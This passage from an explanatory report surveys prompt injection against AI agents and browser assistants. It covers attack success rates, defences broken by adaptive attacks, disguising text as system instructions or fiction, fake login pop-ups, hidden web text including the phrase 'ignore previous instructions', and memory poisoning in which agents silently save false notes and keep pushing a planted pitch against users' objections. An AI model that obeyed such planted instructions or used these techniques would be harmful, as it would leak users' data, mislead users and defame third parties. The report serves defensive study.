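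The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and there is good evidence that they aren't. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% within the first ten and reached practically 100% long before the 200th. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost always fail in others.

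So when the attempts resemble each other, the formula overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. But this dependence also makes a success more dangerous, because a text that works once will probably work again on the same model, which millions of people may be using.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, but they count attempts in different ways. The table gives Anthropic's results for several models.

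| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

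The first four rows cover a single model, whose rate ranges from 0% to 78.6%. Calling a model resistant to prompt injection therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts. The table has no rows for GPT or Gemini models because, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic is the only AI developer that publishes such numbers. The competitions are the better source for those models.

In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker (one who changes the attack in response to the defence) got 100 attempts in each test environment. The success rate was 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, 7.6% with Anthropic's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. These rates are shares of individual attempts, not of environments in which some attack eventually worked. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% rate would give the attacker a 76% chance of at least one success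 in 100 attempts. They aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the published rate. The test clearly shows how much the safeguards around a model contribute. The improved ones cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, a larger drop than switching to the stronger model produced.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, this would be good evidence that the true success rate is below about 2.3%. However, attackers don't pick scenarios at random, and they can keep working on one until an attack succeeds. The Gray Swan result of 2.0% within 15 attempts, from a broader test, shows that some attacks still succeed.

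In September 2026, Anthropic said that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was its most robust so far on an external injection benchmark. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for Mythos 5.2, which again covers injection in agents. The success rate of attacks has clearly fallen across Claude models, but none of these numbers measure how the newest models do against an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely.

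### When the agent knows the user

The later competition ended each attack after one turn, so it couldn't show what happens when a planted instruction keeps shaping the agent's advice over a conversation, especially when the agent also knows a lot about the user.

Wang, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026) with proactive agents, which make suggestions unprompted and can read the user's notes, preferences and history. They imagined a company that wants to sell something through such an agent. The company knows its product but not the user. It can write only the text attached to its own listing, and it can't change any facts about the products.

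The planted text contained general instructions to keep the product at the centre of the comparison, connect it with whatever the user needed, and offer help with the next steps. The agent added the private details itself. For example, it might read in the user's notes that they once had trouble with a certain setup, then present the product as the solution, even though the company never saw the notes.

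Wang's team tested this on 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty. Each case offered three products and ran once, with one proposal and one decision. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models each played the user. The table shows how often the simulated user chose the company's product in three existing test environments for proactive agents, averaged over the six models.

| Environment | Neutral text | Planted directions | Gain in points |
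|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The private details had the largest effect on acceptance. When GPT-5 also played the user in PARE, the direction to focus on the product raised acceptance from 11.8% to 43.8%, and adding the direction to connect it with the user's needs raised it to 79.9%. Offers of help on their own didn't improve on the first direction, but they raised acceptance further when the personal reasons were included.

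A second test supports this reading. Wang and colleagues took 43 pairs of proposals from these runs and showed them to the simulated user again. The user accepted 55.8% of the proposals without personal reasons, and 60.5% after the researchers more than doubled their length. It accepted 90.7% of the proposals with correct personal reasons, although these were shorter than both other versions. It rejected all the proposals that described a setup that didn't match its needs.

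The 77-point gain probably exaggerates the effect of the attack itself. The agent in PARE almost never connected the product with the user's notes when the text was neutral, but nearly always did when the text contained the planted directions. The comparison is therefore partly between an assistant that ignored the notes and one that read them. In ProPerSim, which gives the assistant the user's history automatically, the gain was less than half as large. A fairer control would tell the agent to use the notes for whichever product suits the user best.

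#### How the agent handled objections

In a smaller experiment, the planted text promoted a commitment that would burden the user, such as an unpaid responsibility or a recurring obligation. The user could object, hesitate or propose something else for up to five exchanges. The planted instructions were meant to make the agent answer each objection with a better argument. If the user worried about the effort, for instance, the agent might offer to do part of the work.

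With the planted text, the agent supported the company's goal at some point in 92% of the 25 conversations, up from 32% without it. In 44% of conversations, up from 28%, it still supported the goal after the user replied. When the user resisted, the agent's next reply kept promoting the goal 31.3% of the time, up from 20.8%. Full agreement rose from 8% to 24%.

The first of these differences is large. The last is only six conversations compared with two, which chance could easily produce. The evidence that the agent handles objections differently is somewhat better, because both measures of persistence rose in all five pairings of assistant and user models. In most conversations, though, the agent eventually stopped persisting.

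All the users were simulated, and a language model playing a customer may give in to a well-matched argument more readily than a person spending their own money. Wang and colleagues tested no defences. Their results show a weakness in permission prompts, the usual safeguard, because the user gave permission in every successful attack. An employer's agent might be vulnerable to the same attack if a job applicant's web page told it to relate the applicant to anything the employer had written privately about the vacancy.

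### Training and formatting against planted instructions

Developers teach models to rank instructions by who gave them, using training examples in which a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher-ranking one. The low rates for Claude and GPT models in the competitions suggest that their training works to some degree. Outsiders can't measure how much of this comes from the ranking training, because they have no copy of the same model without it.

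The weak point is that the model has to recognise the rank from the text. In the 2025 competition, contestants who disguised their text as new system instructions eventually broke every model in every scenario. In the later competition, the most successful strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts across all models. Both results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's role partly by how it sounds.

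Other defences change the format of the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the request last. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separately marked parts of the prompt, and also trains the model to follow only the instruction part. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to a planted one, and Meta has released a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way.

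These defences looked excellent until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The 12 included some designed to stop users from misusing a model. The paper starts from the computer security rule that a defence has to hold against someone who knows how it works. Its automated attacks repeat a loop in which a language model proposes texts, the attacker tries them, software scores how close each came to working, and the model revises the best ones. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

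Spotlighting and sandwiching each let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the automated search raised that to over 95%. It also raised the attack success rate against Meta's SecAlign model from 2% to 96%. Against StruQ, the attack succeeded in every case the team tried. Many of the successful texts were written to look like system instructions, and others presented the harmful step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Sandwiching can't help much against the second kind, because reminding the agent of the user's task makes the supposed requirement look more relevant.

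These rates measure something different from the 0.5% and 8.5% in the competition. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. A rate of 96% means that the search nearly always found a working text eventually, not that 96 of the first 100 attempts would work.

The tests also ran on whichever model each defence used, so they don't show that a recent Claude or GPT model would be as vulnerable. However, the later competition gives the SecAlign result some outside support. It included Meta's model, which Dziemian and colleagues group with the open models, and they found those generally less robust than Claude and GPT.

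When a developer reports a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks, this shows that the defence stops known attacks. That is useful because many attackers will copy what they find online. But it is almost no evidence about whether the defence would stop someone willing to spend a day trying to get past it.

### Detectors

Detectors like Lakera Guard are easy to add, since the developer doesn't have to change the model.

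Nasr and colleagues attacked four of these detectors, giving the search access to each detector's score. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against the detectors from Protect AI, Meta and Google, and 71% against one called PIGuard. In the contest, people found 123 texts that got past even the strictest setting. The successful texts often looked like routine office messages, such as a note about a company policy that required the agent to delete a file. A detector that blocked every such note would also block a lot of ordinary correspondence, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

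Some detectors instead check the model's internal activity for signs that a text has taken control. Zendel and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary typing errors can disturb this signal. They also cite a finding that text-based detectors almost always miss attacks unlike the commands they were trained on, which is a serious problem when the attacker can use persuasion without any command.

Other designs rely on a secret. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the planted text rather than the user. But an attacker can write an instruction that applies only in the first run. The search got past MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker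 did.

People were still better at this than software. Nasr's team compared the two on a selection of tasks, and the automated search succeeded on 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded on all of them. A company that tests its agent only with automated attacks will probably underestimate the risk, although automated attackers have had more than a year to improve since then.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having as one layer among several, because they are cheap and stop careless attackers.

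### Fixing the plan before reading

All of these defences rely on the model itself, or a second model, to recognise a bad instruction. Another approach is to design the system so that a bad instruction can do little even if it goes unrecognised. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

Suppose a user writes, "Send Jane the notes from Tuesday's meeting." In CaMeL, one model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that finds Jane's address, finds the notes and sends them to her. A second model reads the emails and files, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as the address. Ordinary software then runs the program. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the passwords aren't forwarded, because the program has no step for that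 and the model that read the instruction can't add one.

An attacker could still try to supply a false address for Jane. The software tracks where each piece of information came from, so a rule can stop it from sending private files to an address it found in a stranger's email. Somebody has to write rules that are strict enough to keep the notes from the attacker without making the user approve every message.

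This design doesn't rely on a model to judge whether text is suspicious, so better wording alone can't defeat its central protection. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was of this type, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the design would withstand attack. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep outside text away from decisions about what to do, because attacks carry over so easily from one model to another. Their competition tested models rather than such designs, so it doesn't show how well the designs hold up either.

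A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. It is awkward for a request like "Deal with whatever my landlord is asking for", where the agent can't know what to do until it has read the email. It is also awkward for open-ended research, where a good researcher reads each page before deciding what to look up next. But the more freedom the developer gives the agent to revise its plan, the more opportunity a planted instruction has to change it.

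Like Saxton's block on tools, a fixed plan does little to protect Jane Doe. If the plan is to search for her name, read the results and write a summary, the hidden line still reaches the model that reads the results. If that model follows it, the software will deliver a slanted summary without departing from the plan.

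## How common planted instructions are on the web

In a study from April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages and found instructions planted for AI models on about one in 124,000. Most of the instructions were meant to disrupt any AI model that read the page. About a tenth were meant to improve the reputation of a product, a website or a person.

### The search

Khodayari and colleagues searched pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They processed about half of its October 2025 crawl, which covered 24.8 million hosts (site names such as news.example.com). They collected phrases like "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and attack reports, then swapped in synonyms, which gave them 3,963 phrases to search for.

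Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected samples and representative pages by hand, and reviewed the remaining cases one at a time. Of 27,860 matches in the crawl, 12,075 were real instructions, found on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line that a web server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display, without inspecting it. This seems reasonable because the phrases have no ordinary use in headers. But headers supplied just over half of all the confirmed instances, so the researchers checked fewer than half by hand, which is less than the word "validated" might suggest.

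Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The researchers searched these services for the phrases directly, so the extra instances help to describe planted instructions but not to estimate how common they are.

An agent that read 100 pages picked at random from the crawl would have about a 0.08% chance of encountering one of these instructions, but real agents don't pick pages at random. Instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, though job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates even when they were popular.

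Most of the instructions were near-copies of each other. They fit 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of the instances. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction then.

Site operators had planted 78% of the planted instructions. Another 20% were in material that other people supply to a site, such as job adverts, and only 1.4% were in comments, forum posts and similar content. So strangers seem to plant few of them on other people's sites. However, Common Crawl has little from social media or pages behind a login, where strangers write a great deal about each other.

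### Reputation and personal information

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. An instance can have several purposes, so the rows overlap.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI models | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Protect personal information | 2,141 | 1,501 |
| Protect copyright | 2,051 | 357 |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
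| Steal data | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Of the 1,521 reputation instances, 1,040 promote content or a product, 542 demand that the model cite a source, 502 demand a positive review, 346 are attempts to add links and 48 promote a job candidate. One template, which describes its page as "the authoritative source" on a topic and instructs models to trust no other, appears 541 times on a single host. One site operator may therefore be responsible for more than a third of the reputation instances.

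Almost all of this is self-promotion, like the hidden text on Kevin Roose's website. None of the categories covers attacks on a named person. The closest published example is a job candidate's hidden text instructing the model to award a perfect score and subtract five points from everyone else. A hiring model that followed this instruction would harm applicants the text doesn't name.

The search found no attacks on people, but that is only weak evidence that none exist. Someone who wanted AI assistants to describe Jane Doe as untrustworthy could write that she is untrustworthy without using any of the phrases in the search.

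The 2,141 personal-information instances are defensive instructions, meant to stop machines from reusing details about someone, such as a profile or a biography. They appear on 1,501 hosts, but at least 1,216 of those came from Censys and Shodan, so we can't infer that many ordinary websites include them.

People use the same technique to protect their personal details and to promote themselves. All of the personal-information instances and all but one of the reputation instances tell the model to abandon its current task. Training a model to ignore commands on web pages therefore also makes it ignore requests for privacy written as commands. Site owners can state their wishes openly in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but AI agents don't consistently follow it. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the web needs a better way to express such preferences.

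Obeying a privacy instruction could also backfire on the person who wrote it. If Jane Doe put one on her own website and a chatbot obeyed, the chatbot would leave out her account of her career but could still use the anonymous blog post about invented quotations.

### How people hide the text

About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Of these, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, 1,996 were in structured data (mostly machine-readable descriptions that sites provide for search engines), and 675 were in comments in the page's code. A smaller number were in metadata such as the text for link previews.

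The other 4,608 instances were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers tried to load those pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the instructions had disappeared and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the rest, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible.

The most common ways of hiding the instructions were to give the text nearly the same colour as the background, cover it with another element, place it outside the visible part of the window, or make it tiny. Many pages combined several of these. The colour test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. People with good eyesight can often read text somewhat below that limit, so a few of these "hidden" instructions may only have been faint.

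### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They picked 100 different instructions and a page containing each one, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Obeyed | Failed with an error |
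|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models with up to 8 billion parameters obeyed planted instructions 8% of the time on plain text, while the other groups averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues argue that rates were higher on plain text because it lacks clues that a passage was hidden.

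Many of the errors occurred because the code was too long for the model, but the errors don't explain most of the difference between formats. Excluding the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. The plain-text rate may even be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes its headers and comments, so the model may never have received the instruction in some of those trials.

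In six trials, a model identified the planted text as malicious but obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates are far below the 90% or more that skilled attackers reached against several defences in experiments. That is unsurprising, since most instructions on the web are crude and nobody had tuned them to a particular model. The trials tested only how models respond to amateurs' instructions while summarising a page.

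They are also a rough guide to reputation. A model that replies with random numbers has clearly followed a hidden command, but when it writes a flattering summary of a flattering page, a reader can't easily tell whether the command made any difference.

### What a search for phrases misses

This search would have missed claims that contain no commands, such as the false blog post about Jane Doe and Thomas Germain's hot dog article. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because the method can also miss unusual wordings, other languages, text inside images, and sites that show an instruction only to AI agents.

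A search for commands can miss most hidden text. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a machine could extract but a person couldn't see, whatever it said. Their software flagged about 1% of the résumés. Over 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, two general detectors that look for commands found 7% and 5% of the résumés with hidden text.

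We can't apply those percentages to the whole web. Applicants were hiding keywords to fool simpler screening software in 2019, before employers commonly used language models. Everyone also has a reason to exaggerate on a résumé. But the study shows that in at least one real setting, people who try to influence how a machine evaluates them mostly do it with claims. The study's detection method works only on hidden text, so it would miss a false accusation in plain view.

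The number of pages also doesn't measure how much harm they cause. Khodayari and colleagues didn't observe any real assistant reading these pages for a user. Thousands of pages with requests for random numbers may never have affected anyone, but a single page could do lasting damage if it ranked first in search results for a private person's name.

### Reports from companies

Several companies that sell security products or AI services published their own findings in 2026. They gain when customers worry about these attacks, so their reports are much more useful for showing what attackers have tried than for judging how common or successful the attempts are.

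Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Malicious instructions were few and unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Palo Alto Networks reported that 37.8% of the planted instructions in its data were in plain view, compared with under 2% of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Much of the difference may be because the company used its own monitoring data, which isn't a random sample of the web. One of the company's examples is a personal website with an invisible instruction for AI systems to rate its owner "extremely qualified".

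#### A three-dollar payment

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a piece of Python software. Hidden text tells an agent that it can fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and the structured data repeats the claim with a payment link. Zscaler built an agent with no spending limit and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox. The agent paid when run on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

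Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but no real money was at stake in the test. SC Media reported that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount that the page requested. The visible page also asked human visitors to pay, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it. Nevertheless, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns.

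Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The page contained hidden instructions to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they were also given the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was given with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Many private people have no official page that a model could use for comparison.

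Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks both report finding the same fake running-shoe site, runners-daily-blog.com. Adding up the cases in company reports would therefore count some of them twice.

#### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

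Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such messages from 31 companies among the links in email traffic. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Any website owner could get free software for making the buttons. Microsoft noted that every message contained a command such as "remember", but this may be partly because its published search queries look for that kind of word.

The report counts attempts, and its only evidence on whether they worked is that results varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier effects in its own Copilot.

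This technique gets around one of the main defences against planted instructions. The text arrives as the user's own message, so a model that ignores every command on a web page could still obey it. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers leave there. An anonymous comment accusing Jane Doe, who has nothing to do with the company, could then carry more weight in every later answer to that user until the user found and deleted the saved note.

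## Security tests of browsers and assistants that act for a user

A chatbot that only answers questions can repeat a lie about someone, but a browser agent can do more damage because it reads and acts on web pages, often inside the user's logged-in accounts. If the agent follows text that a stranger planted, it might copy a private email to that stranger, send a message in the user's name, or save a false note that affects its work for months.

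### What a stranger can reach

Suppose Ben, a magazine editor, wants to commission an article from Jane Doe. He asks his browser agent to read up on her, find a free afternoon in his calendar, email her an invitation and book a restaurant. The table shows how his data moves through these tasks, though many agents can do only some of them.

| Where | What a stranger can write | What private data the agent can read | What it can do next |
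|---|---|---|---|
| Open pages | The page, comments on it, adverts embedded in it | Other tabs, and text Ben has typed into forms | Click links, fill in and submit forms |
| Logged-in accounts | Messages, shared files, comments | Contracts, payments, private messages | Post, pay or change settings as Ben |
| Mail and calendar | Emails and invitations | Letters, appointments, one-time passwords | Reply, forward, delete, accept |
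| Stored memory | Nothing directly, but the agent may save text it read elsewhere | Ben's preferences, contacts and past projects | Apply the notes to later tasks |
| Outgoing messages and purchases | Addresses and payment details that the agent copies | Everything it has read for the task | Send data or money to the stranger |

To steal Ben's data, an attacker needs the agent to read something the attacker wrote, have access to something private, and have a way to send information out. An agent with no access to Ben's accounts, files or notes has little to leak, and one that can't send or submit anything can't deliver what it found. But most useful tasks need all three, and a mailbox alone provides them, because anyone can write to it.

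In 2025 the security team at Brave, which also makes a browser, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's browser Comet. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the user asked Comet only to summarize a page, but hidden instructions on the page made it fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

An agent that can publish can hurt someone without knowing any secrets. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, attacked Scott Shambaugh using public information and a blog. The browser assistants that recommended an invented tour company only had to read a page of reviews to do so.

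### The rule that keeps websites apart

Ordinary browsers prevent much of this theft with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is roughly a website (strictly, a combination of protocol, host name and port). Under the policy, code from one origin can't read or change content from another, even when one page is embedded in the other in a frame. If Ben has his bank open in one tab and a hostile page in another, the hostile page can't read his balance.

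The policy restricts the code on web pages, but an agent works from outside the pages, as Ben does. The agent may be able to read the bank's page and then type what it read into a form on the hostile page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built pages on separate sites, embedded one in another, and asked each agent about the combined page. ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet read the embedded page. Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, and Firefox AI Mode did not.

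The researchers carried out the theft using Atlas. A page contained an instruction to include the embedded content in a summary and enter the summary into a form, which sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded page taking content from the page around it. This version is more worrying because many sensitive sites block other pages from embedding them but may carry adverts themselves. A malicious advert beside Ben's inbox could steal his emails.

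For the other three browsers, the study shows only that the conditions for an attack existed. Their agents could read across sites and enter text, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them. The agents refused even when the user asked them to follow the page's instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't look for sophisticated injections, so a skilled attacker might do better.

The products varied a great deal. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside a page. Copilot in Edge read other tabs without asking permission, but it didn't type into pages even when the user asked, so a hostile page couldn't have exploited it to fill in forms.

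Brave, Google and Microsoft gave what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. That objection is partly fair, since in the test of whether agents obeyed a page, the user had asked them to. But the same-origin policy, which didn't previously depend on a model's behavior, now holds in these browsers only if the model resists prompt injection. According to a later account from the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, and there is no clear way yet to fix the problem while keeping the agents' capabilities.

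Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes similar working attacks, including data theft. The security firm didn't name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) also found that the policy, as browsers now enforce it, doesn't prevent unauthorised data flows between sites.

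Extending the same-origin policy would help, but it wouldn't separate a stranger's email from a private one, because both come from the same mail site. Information can also leak without any planted text. *AgentTell* (2026) studied what a site can infer from an agent's choices, across 9,760 sessions and six models, with the policy intact. For example, an agent that had read about Ben's diabetes in his email might choose sugar-free items on a restaurant's website, and the restaurant could then infer that he has diabetes.

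### A rigged game and a false login

In June 2026 the browser security firm LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, named after a video game whose hero acts under a false belief about reality. In the test, the user asks an agent to solve a puzzle on a web page that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent has adapted, the last step sends it to the user's work account on GitHub, where it copies login credentials and hands them over to win the game.

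All six tools that LayerX tested did this: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension. The test file was harmless, but in a real attack the last step could lead to any site where the user was logged in.

LayerX says its attack worked because agents stop applying their safety rules once they treat the situation as fiction. This fits the competition result, in which an attack that presented the situation as a simulation also succeeded. But LayerX reports no run in which a page requested the credentials without a game, so we can't tell how much the game contributed.

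LayerX also doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many other puzzles failed. Security firms choose successful demonstrations, so the six-out-of-six result shows that each product could fail, but it is very weak evidence of how often users lose credentials this way.

LayerX notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. It lists the problem as fixed in Atlas and says that Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) also reported the findings, but its account of the vendors' responses came from LayerX.

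*LoginTrap*, an academic test by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), measured how often a related trick succeeds. The researchers copied real web pages and added a pop-up that made logging in seem necessary to continue. The pop-up led to a login page that they controlled. Software adapted the pop-up's wording to each page without knowing what task the user had given the agent. An attack succeeded if the agent entered the user's sensitive information on the false login page.

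This happened in 86% of cases on average across the underlying models, and in 79% across different agent designs. Many real tasks include a login step, so a login request is harder to recognise as an attack than a demand for a password. The adaptive attacks of 2025 had exploited the same weakness by presenting a harmful action as a required step in the user's task.

The rates apply to agents that had already reached the copied page, and a real attacker would have to lure them there. The agents had received the sensitive information with their task. An agent that leaves passwords to a password manager, which fills them in only on the correct site, would have less to give away. The averages combine results from different models and agent designs, so we can't use them to tell which commercial browser is safest.

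### Claude for Chrome and other extensions

In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that Anthropic describes as a beta. The extension has nine ready-made tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Calendar, or latest Google Doc and its comments. A click on Claude's website starts a task, but the extension didn't check that a person had made the click, so another extension could fake it. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, examined the extension's code and confirmed this.

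The malicious extension must be able to run code on Claude's website, so Constantin (2026) was too broad in writing, in *AI agent security*, that any extension a user installs could hijack Claude this way. A stranger who can only write web pages can't carry out this attack, and the attacker can't choose what the task asks for. However, a faked click could make Claude read an instruction that a stranger had left in an email or document comment. The Hacker News describes no test that combined a faked click with such an instruction.

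By default, the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one.

Manifold had reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report. The earlier report concerned ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let an extension with no special permissions take private files and send emails, according to Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data*. Anthropic had responded in May by limiting outside requests to the nine tasks, so other extensions could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. But on 14 July it had still not patched the faked click.

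*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) described an attack on the AI features of Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that in some of the demonstrations, a malicious extension could reach files, sensors and browser data.

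### How one page becomes a lasting belief

An agent's memory can spread a false statement even when no one attacks the agent. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals an invented person called Alice liked. Comet listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages on different sites. If one of those pages had made a false claim about which animal Alice liked, Comet could have repeated it.

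The researchers also imagine a fake bank website with a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake during the visit but later remember the number and forget where it came from.

The same could happen to Jane Doe. While reading up on her, Ben's agent finds the anonymous blog post and saves the note "Jane Doe lost her last job for inventing quotations" without recording the source. A month later, Ben asks for a list of reliable writers, and the agent leaves her out. Without the source, it can't judge how reliable the claim is, and it may treat the note as something Ben said. Deleting the blog post wouldn't delete the note, and Jane Doe would have no way of knowing that the note exists.

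A note can also do harm when it is about the user. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a hidden claim that the user's organisation recommends a particular travel company. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company.

#### Experiments with planted memories

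In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker can plant a false memory about the user. They added instructions to documents such as news articles, court filings and code, then asked models with a memory feature to work on those documents. GPT-5.5 saved false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters 99.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For memories meant to direct an agent's later actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

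A saved memory had little effect on unrelated conversations. When the topic was related and the memory was in the model's context, it influenced 42–85% of conversations and 60–89% of agent tasks, depending on the model. A false note about Jane Doe would therefore have the most effect, and could do her the most harm, when Ben asked about her or about writers in general.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried 25 attacks on each of three live services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The results confirm that real products were vulnerable, but they overstate the success rate of a typical attempt because all the attacks had already worked in the laboratory.

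MemGhost is a July 2026 attack on agent memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write emails that make a personal agent save a false memory, say nothing about it to the user, and act on it in a later session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did all three. The attacker can send only one email and never sees the agent's response.

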